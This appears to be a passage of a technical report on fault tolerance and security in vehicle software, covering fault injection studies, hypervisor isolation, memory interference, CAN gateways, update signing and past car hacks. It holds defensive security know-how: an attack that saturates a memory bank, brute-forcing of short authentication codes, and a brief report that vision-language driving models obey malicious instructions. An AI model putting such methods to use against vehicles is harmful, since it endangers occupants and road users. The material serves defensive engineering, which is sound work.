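In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) connected an NVIDIA Jetson computer to the driving simulator CARLA and flipped one, three or five bits in the software for perception, planning or control. Faults in control reduced the share of successful drives the most, and faults in perception the least. This is plausible because control software acts directly on the vehicle, while later images can correct a brief error in perception.

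They also removed camera images at random. With 10% of the images missing, the car still completed 94% of the drives in which it followed another vehicle, but only 55% of those in which it overtook one. These figures come from tests that engineers prepared by hand. When a language model generated the tests, the success rate for overtaking was 62%, and overtaking was still the most sensitive manoeuvre.

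In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in the neural network weights of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In 400 drives in the CARLA simulator, they chose bits for their effect on steering or acceleration and flipped them at a dangerous moment. They compared this with random bits and random timing.

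| Flipped bits | Timing | Too close to the car ahead | Left the lane | Hit the car ahead | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Selected | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Selected | Dangerous moment | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

The choice of bits mattered far more than the timing. On a newer version of OpenPilot, selected bits still caused the car to follow too closely in 35% of drives and leave its lane in 50%.

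The network has over 53 billion possible pairs of bits and the team searched for the worst ones, so these percentages are not the probability that a flipped bit causes a crash. Error-correcting memory would detect the two flipped bits, and the car could then reload the network or switch to its fallback. The experiment therefore mainly shows what happens if the memory lacks this protection or the software does not respond to the detected error.

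Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, falsified the information that unmodified perception software passed to the control software. They simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with false information. The odds of a collision were about 1 to 100 without false information and roughly tripled with it. They were 5.2 times the normal level when the car missed another vehicle, and 2.2 times when it detected one that did not exist.

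Permanent errors were more dangerous than intermittent ones, at 3.9 times the normal odds compared with 2.3. This helps reconcile the study with Yuan and Kurdahi, who found perception faults the least harmful. A flipped bit may corrupt a single result, whereas a gap in the training data can make the system miss the same vehicle in every image until the car reaches it.

Older experiments had already found that selected faults cause hazards far more often than random ones. In 2019, Jha and colleagues injected 5,000 random faults into driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu over several weeks, and none created a hazard. They then used a statistical model to pick 561 faults predicted to be dangerous from a list of 98,400, and 460 of these (82%) created a hazard. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) reports that 1,316 of 3,678 guided injections into OpenPilot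 (36%) were hazardous.

If 5,000 random fault injections produce no hazards, the true hazard rate could still be as high as about 0.06% per injected fault, at 95% confidence. That is much too high to ignore in a large fleet if such faults are common. A carmaker that tests only with random faults could easily miss the few that cause hazards.

About 7% of the random injections crashed or froze the computer, which either a watchdog or a safety island would detect. Another 2% silently changed the driving commands, but the software recovered each time without endangering the car.

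### Redundant perception and shared blind spots

Checkers and backup computers work better if a second perception system detects what the first one misses. Engineers disagree about how far they can rely on the second system to do this. Salay and colleagues recommended using several pedestrian detectors with different models and training images, so that a disagreement between them would reveal an error. Others argue that the same scenes are difficult for different networks, whoever trains them.

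A calculation supports the sceptics. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to detect, for example because they wear dark clothes at night, and two teams train separate networks with no code or images in common. Each network misses 10% of the hard cases and 0.01% of the others, or about 1.1 in 1,000 pedestrians overall. If the misses were independent, both networks would miss the same pedestrian about 1.2 times in a million. But both miss 10% × 10% of the hard cases, which alone amount to 100 in a million pedestrians, about 80 times as many.

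Using different types of sensor helps more than using different networks, because the hard cases differ from one type of sensor to another. A lidar measures distances with its own light, so darkness hardly affects it. But bad weather can degrade several sensors at once, and Nascimento and colleagues cite research on physical-world attacks that target the combined data of several sensors. If a single network merges the sensors' data, its errors affect all of it.

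Designers also have to decide what the car does when the systems disagree. If it brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle, it overlooks fewer obstacles but brakes more often when nothing is there. Waiting for both to agree has the opposite effects. The junction experiment supports braking on either report, because missed vehicles raised the odds of a collision more than false detections did. However, it covered only crossing traffic, so it is weak evidence about sudden braking on a motorway. Comparing the systems' reports also requires both sensors to time-stamp their data consistently.

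Redundant perception is worth having, but carmakers should measure its benefit by running both perception systems on the same scenes and counting the pedestrians that both miss. To show with 95% confidence that joint misses affect fewer than one pedestrian in a million, they would need a sample of about three million pedestrians with no joint misses. The sample would also need a realistic share of hard cases, which are the most difficult to collect.

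### End-to-end driving networks

Traditional driving software passes a list of objects from perception to planning. Engineers can inspect the list, test perception and planning separately, and put checks between them. An end-to-end network removes this interface by turning sensor data directly into a path or a steering command.

Salay and colleagues advised against this approach in 2017, arguing that such a network no longer has separate units to develop and verify, and that any structure inside it can change when developers retrain it. Developers have pursued the approach anyway. A recent example is Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes in its tests with damaged camera images because of the model's "production-oriented design".

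*Lost in Fog* (2026) describes about 18,000 trials of a related model, Alpamayo R1, in 1,996 driving scenarios with eight kinds of sensor disturbance. The model produces written reasoning along with its path. When a disturbance changed the reasoning, the path also tended to deviate more, so a monitor could treat a change in the reasoning as a warning. Such a monitor would partly replace the lost interface, but it would not detect mistakes that the model makes consistently. The trials did not feed the model's decisions back into the traffic, so they could not measure how often the car would have crashed.

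Driving models that accept written instructions make partitioning harder. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), bit errors in the instructions to one model increased its average path error from 0.29 to 1.83 metres and more than doubled its collision rate. None of the tested models could effectively resist malicious instructions without an added defence. If passengers can instruct such a model through the infotainment screen, a QM system sends input directly to the software that steers the car. The safety-critical side should therefore accept only a short list of fixed commands, such as a destination or a request to stop.

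There is little evidence on whether end-to-end networks or modular software tolerate faults better. Yuan and Kurdahi measured success rates of 85% for an end-to-end network and 89% for modular software on sharp bends with 10% of camera images missing. But their network, PilotNet, is a simple lane-keeping model, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026.

Engineers can still monitor an end-to-end system from outside. *Argus* (2025) presents a framework that monitors for hazards during driving and intervenes to reduce them. A checker can also examine the network's output, which is easier if the network outputs a whole path. If the network outputs only a steering angle, the checker must first predict where the car will go.

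The checker also needs its own perception because the driving software gives it no list of objects. This makes the design more expensive but removes the dependence that caused the collisions with the lorry. Some end-to-end networks do provide a list of objects as an extra output, but a checker that relied on it would miss the same objects as the network.

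## Separating software that shares one computer

A checker that stops a faulty planner needs intact data and enough processor time, but other software on the same chip can corrupt the data or use up the time. A music player that shares a chip with an emergency-braking program can stay QM only if it cannot interfere with that program's memory, timing and execution, or exchange of information. Schildbach lists a basic measure for each: a memory protection unit for memory, a central watchdog for timing and execution, and end-to-end protection for messages. A large chip with many cores and a graphics processor needs several more measures.

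### Memory

*Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone, 2022) quotes the standard's examples of memory faults. The contents of a program's memory may become corrupted, or one program may read or write memory that belongs to another. Mistaken writes are the more obvious danger, but mistaken reads can also do harm. For example, if the braking program reads the music player's memory, it may treat part of a song as the distance to the car ahead.

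In a small controller, a memory protection unit compares every address with a short list of permitted ranges. Large chips use address translation instead. If the player runs in a virtual machine, each write goes through these steps:

1. The player's instruction contains a virtual address, which is only a label for a place in memory.
2. A table that the player's operating system maintains converts the label to an address within the memory that the virtual machine appears to own.
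3. A second table, which the hypervisor maintains, converts that address to a real location in the memory chips and lists the permitted types of access.
4. If the second table has no suitable entry, the processor blocks the write and starts the hypervisor's error handling, which can shut down the virtual machine.

The player's second table has no entry for the braking program's memory, so no address the player uses can map to that memory. A corrupted operating system in the player's virtual machine cannot change this, because the processor lets only the hypervisor edit the second table.

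Some devices write to memory without going through the processor, which is known as direct memory access. When a Wi-Fi adapter receives part of a song, it copies the data to an address that its driver software has set. If the driver sets the wrong address, the song can overwrite the braking program's data, and the processor's tables cannot prevent this because the write bypasses the processor. The chip therefore needs an IOMMU, a circuit that translates and checks the addresses devices use. The hypervisor assigns the adapter to the player's virtual machine and gives the IOMMU a table that covers only that machine's memory.

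The supplier Virtual Open Systems argues in *VOSYSmonitor, a Low Latency Monitor Layer for Mixed-Criticality Systems on ARMv8-A* that systems based on virtual machines usually lack the hardware to fully isolate such devices and graphics processors. The company sells a competing product, and the paper dates from 2017, but integrators should still check this on every chip because one device without an IOMMU in front of it can defeat the whole memory partition.

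### Processor time

The timing faults listed in the standard include blocked execution, incorrect allocation of execution time and deadlock, in which two programs wait for each other forever. The simplest protection is to give the braking program its own processor core. If the two programs must share a core, the operating system or hypervisor can follow a fixed schedule. In every 10 milliseconds, for example, the braking program might run for the first 6 and the player for the remaining 4. A timer then stops the player even if it has not finished.

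The schedule works only if the braking program always finishes within its 6 milliseconds. Engineers therefore need an upper bound on its running time, called the worst-case execution time. A watchdog can detect that the program has exceeded the bound but cannot recover the lost time.

Cesarano and colleagues point out that safety and security place different requirements on a schedule. For safety, the player must not reduce the processor time available to the braking program. For security, the player must also be unable to detect when the braking program is running, because an attacker could use the timing to extract information. A schedule that satisfies ISO 26262 may therefore still leak data.

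### Messages through shared memory

The two sides usually have to exchange some data, for example when the driver uses the infotainment screen to set a gap of 2 seconds to the car ahead. They often do this through a small area of memory that both virtual machines can access, with an interrupt called a "doorbell" to announce each new message. *Jiao* (2026), a paper on robots that run software of mixed criticality, notes that the software in the partitions remains responsible for what the messages mean. If the infotainment software sent a gap of 0.02 seconds by mistake, the hypervisor would still deliver it.

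The driver-assistance software can protect itself in several steps:

1. The infotainment software writes the setting with a counter, the time and a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message. The driver-assistance software has permission only to read this area.
2. The driver-assistance software copies the message to its own memory before checking it. Otherwise the infotainment software could change the message between the check and its use.
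3. It recalculates the checksum to detect damage, and uses the counter and the time to detect lost, repeated or late messages.
4. It accepts the setting only if the gap is within a permitted range, such as 1 to 3 seconds. If any check fails, it keeps the last valid setting.

The range check matters most here, because a defective program can put a wrong value in a correctly formed message. Reading the buffer at fixed times is also safer than reading it after every doorbell, since too many interrupts could use up processor time. A literature review, *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025), lists further measures, including signing data and keeping several copies of it in memory.

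### Chips, cores, hypervisors, separation kernels and containers

Carmakers can choose among several kinds of partition, which leave different parts of the computer shared.

| Arrangement | What it separates | What the programs still share |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chips | Processors, caches, memory and operating systems | Often the power supply, cooling and network |
| Separate cores under one operating system | Processor time and the smallest caches | Operating system, larger caches, memory and devices |
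| Hypervisor | Operating systems, memory regions and assigned devices | Hypervisor, larger caches, memory channels and often the graphics processor |
| Separation kernel | The same as a hypervisor, with very little shared software | A small kernel, larger caches and memory channels |
| Linux containers | Each program's view of files, devices and other programs | The whole Linux kernel with its drivers, larger caches and memory channels |

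A separation kernel is a small program that divides the hardware into partitions and allows only the connections the designers have defined. Many separation kernels also run virtual machines, so they overlap with hypervisors. *The Quest-V Separation Kernel for Mixed Criticality Systems* (2013) describes an early example in which each partition manages its own cores, memory and devices, without a hypervisor allocating them during operation.

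Jailhouse, an open-source hypervisor from Siemens, follows a similar approach. According to *Look Mum, no VM Exits! (Almost)* (2017), it deliberately has no scheduler and no virtual processors. Each partition gets real cores and direct access to its devices. This leaves less code to verify, but a core reserved for emergency braking cannot run infotainment software, even when idle. According to *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2023), Jailhouse also relies on Linux to start the computer, unlike its competitor Bao. A carmaker using Jailhouse would have to show that a Linux fault during start-up cannot misconfigure the partitions.

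Green Hills Software says customers use its INTEGRITY separation kernel in ASIL D electronics. It criticises hypervisors that bundle drivers and other services into one large program, because this creates many shared points of failure. The company has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the argument is sound because a defect in a shared driver can affect every partition that depends on it.

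**VOSYSmonitor**, a product from Virtual Open Systems, uses TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides hardware and software into a "secure" and a "normal" world. Software in the normal world cannot access secure-world memory or devices. *VOSYSmonitor, a TrustZone-based Hypervisor for ISO 26262 Mixed-critical System* (Lucas, Chappuis and colleagues) describes how a safety-critical operating system runs in the secure world and Linux in the normal one. Linux can use the safety-critical core only when the safety-critical system is idle. The company says the product meets ASIL C requirements and ensures freedom from interference.

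VOSYSmonitor also tests its own partition at regular intervals. It checks the memory and device settings, compares its code with a stored checksum and reads the settings that determine the processor's speed. If a test fails, VOSYSmonitor can restart Linux, shut Linux down or move the safety-critical system to a core in another cluster. Shutting Linux down takes about 6 microseconds and moving the safety-critical system takes about 19, based on the cycle counts in the paper.

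Detection can take much longer, because the customer can set the interval between tests to anything from 1 millisecond to 10 seconds. A fault could therefore remain undetected for up to 10 seconds, fifty times the 200 milliseconds that BMW's driving system allows for switching to its fallback. At the 1-millisecond setting, the tests take between 4% and 5% of one core's time. Lucas and colleagues measured all these times while no other software was using the caches, so the times could be longer in a car.

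**Red Hat In-Vehicle Operating System**, a version of Linux, runs QM software in a container. According to Red Hat, devices and files outside the container's view of the file system are invisible to the QM programs. Containers save memory and processor time because they do not need a complete operating system for each partition. But QM programs, such as a music player, use the same Linux kernel as the safety-critical programs, so a kernel defect that a QM program triggers could stop both.

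Red Hat says the kernel code used by ASIL B programs meets ASIL B and that it has analysed the remaining kernel code for possible interference. It tests the kernel by sending random inputs from the QM side, and measures the response times of safety-critical programs while the QM side is under heavy load. Red Hat gives no figures for these tests. An external ASIL B watchdog is the last safeguard.

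Red Hat says the product's certificate covers applications up to ASIL B on certain hardware, so it does not cover an ASIL D braking program. Documentation from CentOS, a Linux project backed by Red Hat, describes one solution, in which a hypervisor runs Red Hat's system in one virtual machine and an ASIL D operating system in another. The ASIL D software then depends on the hypervisor but not on Linux.

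### Why memory protection does not prevent delays

Address translation controls which memory a program can use, but not how much the program slows others by using that memory. The music player and the braking program can run on different cores, in different virtual machines, with no memory in common, and still compete for the same hardware.

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Each core normally has its own small cache and shares a larger one with other cores. When the infotainment software processes a large image, its data may push the braking program's data out of the shared cache. The braking program then has to fetch that data again from main memory, which is much slower. Memory protection does not prevent this, because the infotainment software never accesses the braking program's data.

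**Main memory.** Memory chips are divided into banks that can work in parallel, but each bank handles only one request at a time. *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems* (Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that sends eight requests, one to each of eight banks. Without competition, the program finishes in one unit of time. If another program also sends one request to each bank, the first program waits at most one extra unit. But if the other program sends all eight of its requests to the same bank, the delay can reach eight units, because the first program must wait for its slowest request.

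In the worst case, every request needs a different row of the same bank. The bank then delivers 64 bytes about every 60 nanoseconds:

64 bytes / 60 ns ≈ 1.07 GB/s

On NVIDIA's Jetson Orin AGX, a computer with 256 memory banks, Sullivan and colleagues measured what they call the guaranteed bandwidth at 1.04 GB/s, about 0.5% of the theoretical peak of 204.8 GB/s. Newer generations of memory hardly improve this figure, because they are faster mainly by having more banks.

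Driver assistance may use the graphics processor for its neural network while infotainment uses it for maps and animations. *RTGPU* (2025) explains that in systems with deadlines, running one program at a time wastes capacity, but running several at once makes them compete. Assigning programs to separate groups of cores is not enough, because they still share cache and memory. *Mosaic* (2026), which predicts how much programs slow each other down, has to account for this sharing. It covers data-centre and desktop graphics processors, so the size of the effect in a vehicle is uncertain.

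**Clock speed.** Cores often run in clusters that share one clock. *HiDVFS* (2026) reports that the eight cores of the Jetson Orin NX form two such clusters. If the power-saving software slows one cluster because the infotainment load is low, it also slows any driver-assistance program running on that cluster, regardless of the program's priority.

Dedicated cores ensure freedom from timing interference only if engineers also control the shared hardware. The 2025 literature review cites work that makes the broader claim that dedicated cores ensure freedom from interference.

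### How large the slowdowns are

Suppose a driver-assistance program takes 20 milliseconds to process a camera image when it runs alone, and a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds. The program must finish each image before the next one arrives. It still meets this deadline if infotainment software slows it by a factor of 1.5, to 30 milliseconds, but misses it at a factor of 2, or 40 milliseconds. The largest slowdown that still meets the deadline is a factor of 33 / 20 = 1.65.

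Slowed by a factor of 2, the program falls 7 milliseconds further behind with each image if it processes them all in order. After 30 images, or about one second, its results are roughly 0.2 seconds late, and at motorway speed the car travels about 6 metres in that time. A watchdog would detect the delay and switch the function off. The driver could then take over, but the infotainment software would have disabled driver assistance without breaching memory protection.

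Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (*Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time*, 2025) and Oliveira, Costa and colleagues (*H-MBR*, 2025) measured such slowdowns with image-processing programs. Sullivan and colleagues used image-processing programs and a synthetic test. The last column of the table applies each result to the 20-millisecond task.

| Platform | Program under test | Competing load | Slowdown | 20 ms becomes |
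|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 | Synthetic: reads a large array | Three cores write to a single memory bank | 88 | 1,760 ms |
| Rockchip RK3568 | Finds stable regions in an image | Another core writes continuously | 6.2 | 124 ms |
| AMD ZCU104 with the Bao hypervisor | Image processing from an automotive test suite | A virtual machine with three cores writes continuously | 2.3 | 46 ms |
| Rockchip RK3588 | Tracks objects in video | Another core loads data into the shared cache | 1.10 | 22 ms |

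The first three would miss the 33-millisecond deadline. The factor of 88 is an extreme case, because the program did almost nothing except read memory and Sullivan and colleagues designed the load to cause the greatest possible delay. Ordinary infotainment software is unlikely to send all its requests to one bank, but an attacker who controlled it could do so deliberately. The attack is also hard to notice because it used less than 440 MB/s, the lowest traffic of the four loads tested.

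On the RK3588, Pradhan and colleagues found negligible slowdowns for programs whose data fitted into a core's own cache and much larger ones for programs that relied on the shared cache. The low value for object tracking therefore does not mean that the chip is safe, and engineers have to measure their own software on their own chip. These experiments show that the problem is real, but none used production driver-assistance software, so they do not indicate how often it would cause a missed deadline in a car.

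### What cache partitions and bandwidth limits recover

Engineers can reserve part of the shared cache for driver assistance. The Arm chips that Pradhan and colleagues tested divide the cache into four groups, and the system software assigns each group to certain cores. Another method, cache colouring, needs no special hardware. The operating system or hypervisor chooses memory addresses so that each program's data can occupy only certain parts of the cache. Neither method was consistently better.

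A hypervisor can limit memory bandwidth by giving each core a budget of memory accesses per period. In the system that Oliveira and colleagues added to the Bao hypervisor, a counter in each core counts its memory accesses. When the count reaches the budget, the hypervisor pauses the core, and a timer restarts it when the next period begins.

| Measure | Platform and competing load | Slowdown without it | Slowdown with it |
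|---|---|---|---|
| Half the cache reserved for object tracking | RK3568, reading | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| A quarter of the cache reserved for object tracking | RK3568, writing | 1.59 | 2.8 |
| Three quarters of the cache reserved for image regions | RK3568, writing | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Strict bandwidth budget | ZCU104, writing | 2.3 | None |
| Budget of 53 MB/s | Simulated four-core chip, writing to one bank | 6.2 | 1.1 |

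Cache partitions reduced interference from reads but not from continuous writes. The cores in the RK3568 send long series of writes past the shared cache directly to memory, where a cache partition has no effect. The partition can even make things worse by leaving the protected program with less cache. When Pradhan and colleagues turned off this cache bypass, the slowdown for image regions fell to a factor of 2.2 without a partition and 1.72 with three quarters of the cache. At 1.72, the 20-millisecond task would take about 34 milliseconds and still miss its deadline.

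They also tested NVIDIA's Orin, which has three clusters of four cores. Each cluster has its own shared cache, and all three share another cache that the chip cannot partition in this way. A program that calculates depth from stereo images ran slower with a quarter or half of its cluster's cache than with no partition. Moving the competing program to another cluster worked much better and left only a minimal slowdown.

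*HiDVFS* supports this approach. A safety-critical task on the Orin NX took about 10.1 milliseconds and had a deadline of 15.1 milliseconds. While other software ran in the second cluster, the task's response time varied by no more than 0.15 milliseconds, and it met every deadline. But each test covered only 200 runs, or ten seconds of operation, which is far too short to support an ASIL claim. A dedicated cluster also takes up half the processor cores of an Orin NX, or a third of those of the larger Orin.

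Bandwidth limits were more effective, but they slow the infotainment software considerably. In the simulated chip, three infotainment cores shared a limit of 53 MB/s, about 1% of the more than 5 GB/s they could read without one. Refreshing one uncompressed 4K screen 60 times a second requires about 2 GB/s. The display hardware reads this data directly, so a limit on processor cores would not cover it, and the system needs a separate limit for such devices.

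How often the limit's budget restarts also affects performance. Oliveira and colleagues found that restarting it every microsecond reduced the infotainment side's performance by 14.3%, even when that side never exceeded its budget. The loss fell to 2% with a restart every 2 microseconds and to below 1% with one every 10.

Sullivan and colleagues propose counting requests to each memory bank separately. Infotainment could then use 53 MB/s from every bank instead of 53 MB/s in total. In their simulation, ordinary programs ran 5.74 times as fast on average as under the single limit, while the protected program's worst slowdown rose only from 1.1 to 1.13. The circuit would add less than 0.5% to the chip's area and reduce its maximum clock speed by 3%. Carmakers cannot add it to existing chips, and only simulations support the result.

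For now, the most practical solution is probably to give the driver-assistance software its own cluster of processor cores, limit the memory bandwidth of everything else, and measure the remaining slowdown under the worst load the engineers can construct. If the driver-assistance software still misses deadlines, it needs a separate chip or at least separate memory.

### When the hypervisor itself fails

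Every partition depends on the hypervisor, so a fault there can affect safety-critical and non-safety-critical software at once. Cinque, De Simone and Marchetta (2022), in *Certify the Uncertified*, tested how well the Jailhouse hypervisor contains such faults. They ran Linux in one partition of a small two-core computer and FreeRTOS, an operating system for tasks with deadlines, in the other. While Jailhouse was handling requests from the partitions, they flipped random bits in the processor's registers, which hold the values in use.

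The milder tests flipped one bit once every 100 calls to the function that handles exceptions from the FreeRTOS partition. Most of the one-minute tests had no visible effect, but in 30% the fault spread and crashed the whole system. In a few, only the FreeRTOS partition stopped, and Linux could shut it down and recover its core. Only a small minority of the visible failures therefore stayed in their partition.

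The stronger tests flipped bits in several registers at once, every 50 calls. When the faults affected the Linux side, Jailhouse correctly refused to create the partition. When they affected the core for FreeRTOS, Jailhouse created a partition that did nothing, yet reported it as running. In a car, driver assistance could stop while the hypervisor indicated that everything was normal. The watchdog should therefore require a regular signal from the driver-assistance program itself, not from the hypervisor.

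*IRIS* (2023) describes similar tests of Xen, a widely used hypervisor. The test program flipped single bits in the record where the processor stores a virtual machine's state. Only the virtual machine crashed in 1% of tests, while the hypervisor crashed in 15%, so most of the failures were again not confined to one partition. The remaining tests did not affect the hypervisor.

These percentages are not failure rates for cars, because both teams placed the faults where they were likely to affect the hypervisor and neither used a certified automotive product. A lockstep processor would detect many of the register errors in the Jailhouse tests, and the Orin's cores belong to a family that supports lockstep. Lockstep would not help if a virtual machine's request triggered a programming error in the hypervisor.

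The hypervisor has to meet the highest ASIL of any software that relies on it, and an external watchdog has to detect when it fails. In a driverless car, the fallback must not depend on the same hypervisor.

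## Gateways and messages between the two sides

Giving the driving software its own computer removes its dependence on a shared hypervisor, but the two sides still have to exchange data. Four kinds of traffic cross between them:

- The driving side sends the speed, remaining range and warnings to the display.
- The infotainment side sends destinations and map data to the driving side.
- Workshop tools and the manufacturer's servers send diagnostic requests to ECUs on both sides, and the ECUs reply with fault codes and measurements.
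- The telematics unit downloads software updates and passes them to the ECUs that need them.

Display data is the easiest to secure because it only has to leave the safety-critical side. A gateway can copy the vehicle's speed to the infotainment network and discard anything that comes back. Diagnostics are much harder to secure because a request may have to reach almost any ECU, and the protocol that reads fault codes can also restart an ECU or move a part to test it.

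*0-days & Mitigations*, a 2019 paper by Cai, Wang and Zhang of Tencent's security laboratory, describes a routine use of diagnostics in BMW cars. When the car is parked, its telematics unit sends diagnostic requests through the gateway to ECUs on several networks, then uploads their replies to BMW's servers. A gateway that blocked all diagnostic requests from the telematics unit would disable this service.

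### One message through a gateway

Many ECUs communicate over a Controller Area Network (CAN), in which all the ECUs on a pair of wires receive every message. A classic CAN message contains an identifier for the type of message and up to 8 bytes of data. It has no sender address, so an ECU that receives a "wheel speed" message cannot identify which ECU sent it.

Suppose a passenger in a driverless car presses "stop" on the touchscreen. The infotainment computer sends a stop request, and a well-designed gateway handles it as follows:

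1. The gateway notes which network the request came from. This is its only reliable evidence of the sender. A brake command from the infotainment network must be wrong, whatever its identifier.
2. It looks up the identifier in a list of messages that may pass from the infotainment network to the driving network. If the identifier is missing, the gateway discards the message.
3. It checks that the message has the right length and a permitted value, here "stop" or "cancel". Some checks also depend on the state of the car. For example, a command to test the steering motor should pass only when the car is parked.
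4. It counts the requests and discards any above a limit, such as ten per second.
5. It copies the message to the driving network. The driving computer treats it as a request, looks for a safe place to stop and brakes when it finds one.

The rate limit protects the driving network from a defective infotainment computer. On a CAN network that carries 500,000 bits per second, a full message takes about 0.25 milliseconds, so roughly 4,000 fit into a second. A program stuck in a loop could use all of that capacity, but a limit of ten messages per second restricts it to 0.25%.

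A simple gateway may filter only by identifier and skip the third step. This is particularly risky for diagnostics, because a harmless query and a dangerous command to the same ECU can have the same identifier and differ only in their data.

The gateway also becomes part of the safety argument. If the carmaker relies on it to keep infotainment faults from affecting the brakes, its filter has to meet the ASIL of the braking requirement.

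### Protection against corruption and forgery

A message can change in transit, for instance if a memory fault in the gateway alters a value during copying. As with messages in shared memory, a counter lets the receiver detect lost or repeated messages, and a checksum lets it detect damage. With an 8-bit checksum, a randomly garbled message has about a 1 in 256 chance of passing. Designers choose checksum formulas that catch the most common errors every time.

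These measures do not stop an attacker, who can calculate the same numbers. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) found a counter and a checksum in the messages that command a Jeep Cherokee's power steering to turn the wheel, but they could still send messages that the steering accepted.

Preventing forgery requires a secret, commonly a key shared by the sender and receiver. The sender uses the key to calculate an authentication code from the message and a counter. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. An intruder without the key cannot calculate the code, and the counter prevents the intruder from replaying an old message.

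Because a classic CAN message carries at most 8 bytes of data, designers often shorten the authentication code. A 24-bit code has about 16.8 million possible values, so an intruder who sent 100 guesses per second would need about 47 hours on average to find a valid one. If the gateway limited messages to ten per second, this would take 19 days, and the receiver should raise an alarm long before then.

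A message with a valid authentication code can still contain false data. If a wheel-speed sensor sticks at 30 kilometres per hour while the car is travelling at 100, the brake ECU sends the value 30 with the correct counter, checksum and authentication code. An intruder who controls the brake ECU can also send false values with valid codes, because the ECU holds the key. The receiver can detect a false speed only by comparing it with independent information, such as satellite positioning or the speed of the drive motor.

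### Reserved network time for critical traffic

Even a correct and authentic message is useless if it arrives too late. CAN is too slow for camera images, so newer cars also use Ethernet, where one cable may carry images, music and brake requests. An ordinary Ethernet switch queues packets and, when the queue is full, discards new ones regardless of importance.

Time-Sensitive Networking, a set of additions to Ethernet, lets designers protect critical traffic, mainly by reserving part of the bandwidth for each class of traffic or by giving each class its own time slots. Time slots require the devices to have synchronised clocks.

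In *Time-Sensitive Autonomous Architectures*, Ferraro, Palazzi and colleagues (2023) tested bandwidth reservation in a Maserati Quattroporte that steered itself around an oval course in a car park. One computer calculated the car's position ten times a second and sent it over Ethernet to a second computer, which controlled steering and speed. A laptop sent interfering traffic over the same connection. A run counted as successful if the car completed five laps.

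| Run | Interfering traffic | Priority (position / interference) | Bandwidth setting (position / interference) | Five laps completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | None | None | Yes |
| B | Yes | None | None | No |
| C | Yes | 7 / 1 | 100 / 10 | Yes |
| D | Yes | 7 / 1 | 100 / 50 | Yes |
| E | Yes | 1 / 7 | 1 / 100 | Yes |

In run B, more than 35% of the packets between the two computers were lost, and the team had to stop the car. The position data needed only 7.3 kilobytes per second, less than 0.01% of what a gigabit Ethernet cable can carry. A critical message can therefore be lost even if it needs almost no bandwidth.

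Run E succeeded even though the interfering traffic had higher priority and a larger share. This suggests that when the critical data is this small, guaranteeing it a small share and limiting other traffic matters more than giving it high priority. Delays did increase as the interfering traffic's share grew.

A high-priority packet may still have to wait, because a switch normally finishes sending one packet before it starts the next. Sending a 1,500-byte packet takes 12 microseconds on a gigabit cable. That delay is negligible for steering, but it can recur at every switch along the way.

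The test shows that the principle works in a real car, but only at low speed and with artificial interference. In a simulator, where the car drove faster, it could not complete a lap without reserved bandwidth. The car also followed a recorded path without having to detect obstacles. A production car would have many more critical data flows competing for the reserved bandwidth.

The switch must also identify which traffic is critical. If it uses the priority marked in each packet, a defective infotainment computer can mark its audio packets as urgent. Assigning priority by the physical port through which a packet enters is safer.

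### Software updates as an authorised way in

Software updates are the most powerful route across the boundary, because an update can replace the very program that decides which messages to trust. A carmaker that makes an exception to Le Lann's ban on imported code therefore needs checks at several points:

1. The telematics unit checks the server's certificate to confirm that it is communicating with the carmaker.
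2. The receiving ECU checks a digital signature on the update. The carmaker creates the signature with a private key, while the ECU holds only a public key that can verify signatures but not create them.
3. The ECU checks that the update is for this vehicle and is newer than the installed version. Otherwise an intruder could install an old, genuinely signed version with a known defect.
4. The safety-critical side decides when to install the update, for example only when the car is parked and its battery has enough charge.
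5. The ECU keeps the old version until the new one has started and passed its self-tests.

The receiving ECU has to verify the signature itself, because the telematics unit is the computer most exposed to intruders. Checking the server's identity is still worthwhile as a separate barrier. The update service in a 2020 Nissan Leaf lacked this check, and SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-32057* (2026) explains that attackers could therefore impersonate the servers. NVD's *CVE-2025-32057* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classifies the flaw as improper certificate validation.

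A checksum cannot replace a signature. In the BMW study, Cai and colleagues found that the infotainment computer protected a downloaded configuration file only with a checksum, so an impostor could supply a false file with a matching checksum. They also found that, in one case, data could change between signature verification and use. The ECU should therefore copy an update into protected memory before verifying it.

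None of the security checks can show that a genuine update is free of defects, as the 2025 Jeep Wrangler update failure demonstrated. The fifth check helps only if the self-tests reveal the defect.

### Three cars as tests of the boundary

Security researchers have tested these boundaries by breaking into an exposed unit and trying to reach the rest of the car. *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf*, presented in 2025 by Evdokimov and Motspan of the security company PCAutomotive, is a third such study, alongside the Jeep and BMW studies.

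| | Jeep Cherokee (2014 model) | BMW (four models built 2012–2017) | Nissan Leaf (2020 model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
| Unit entered | Radio | Infotainment computer and telematics unit | Infotainment computer |
| Separation | A second chip inside the radio | A central gateway with a list of permitted diagnostic commands | A second chip inside the infotainment unit, and a separate gateway |
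| Why it failed | The chip accepted unverified software | The gateway forwarded standard diagnostic commands to other networks | The chip had a programming error, and the gateway let diagnostic messages through |
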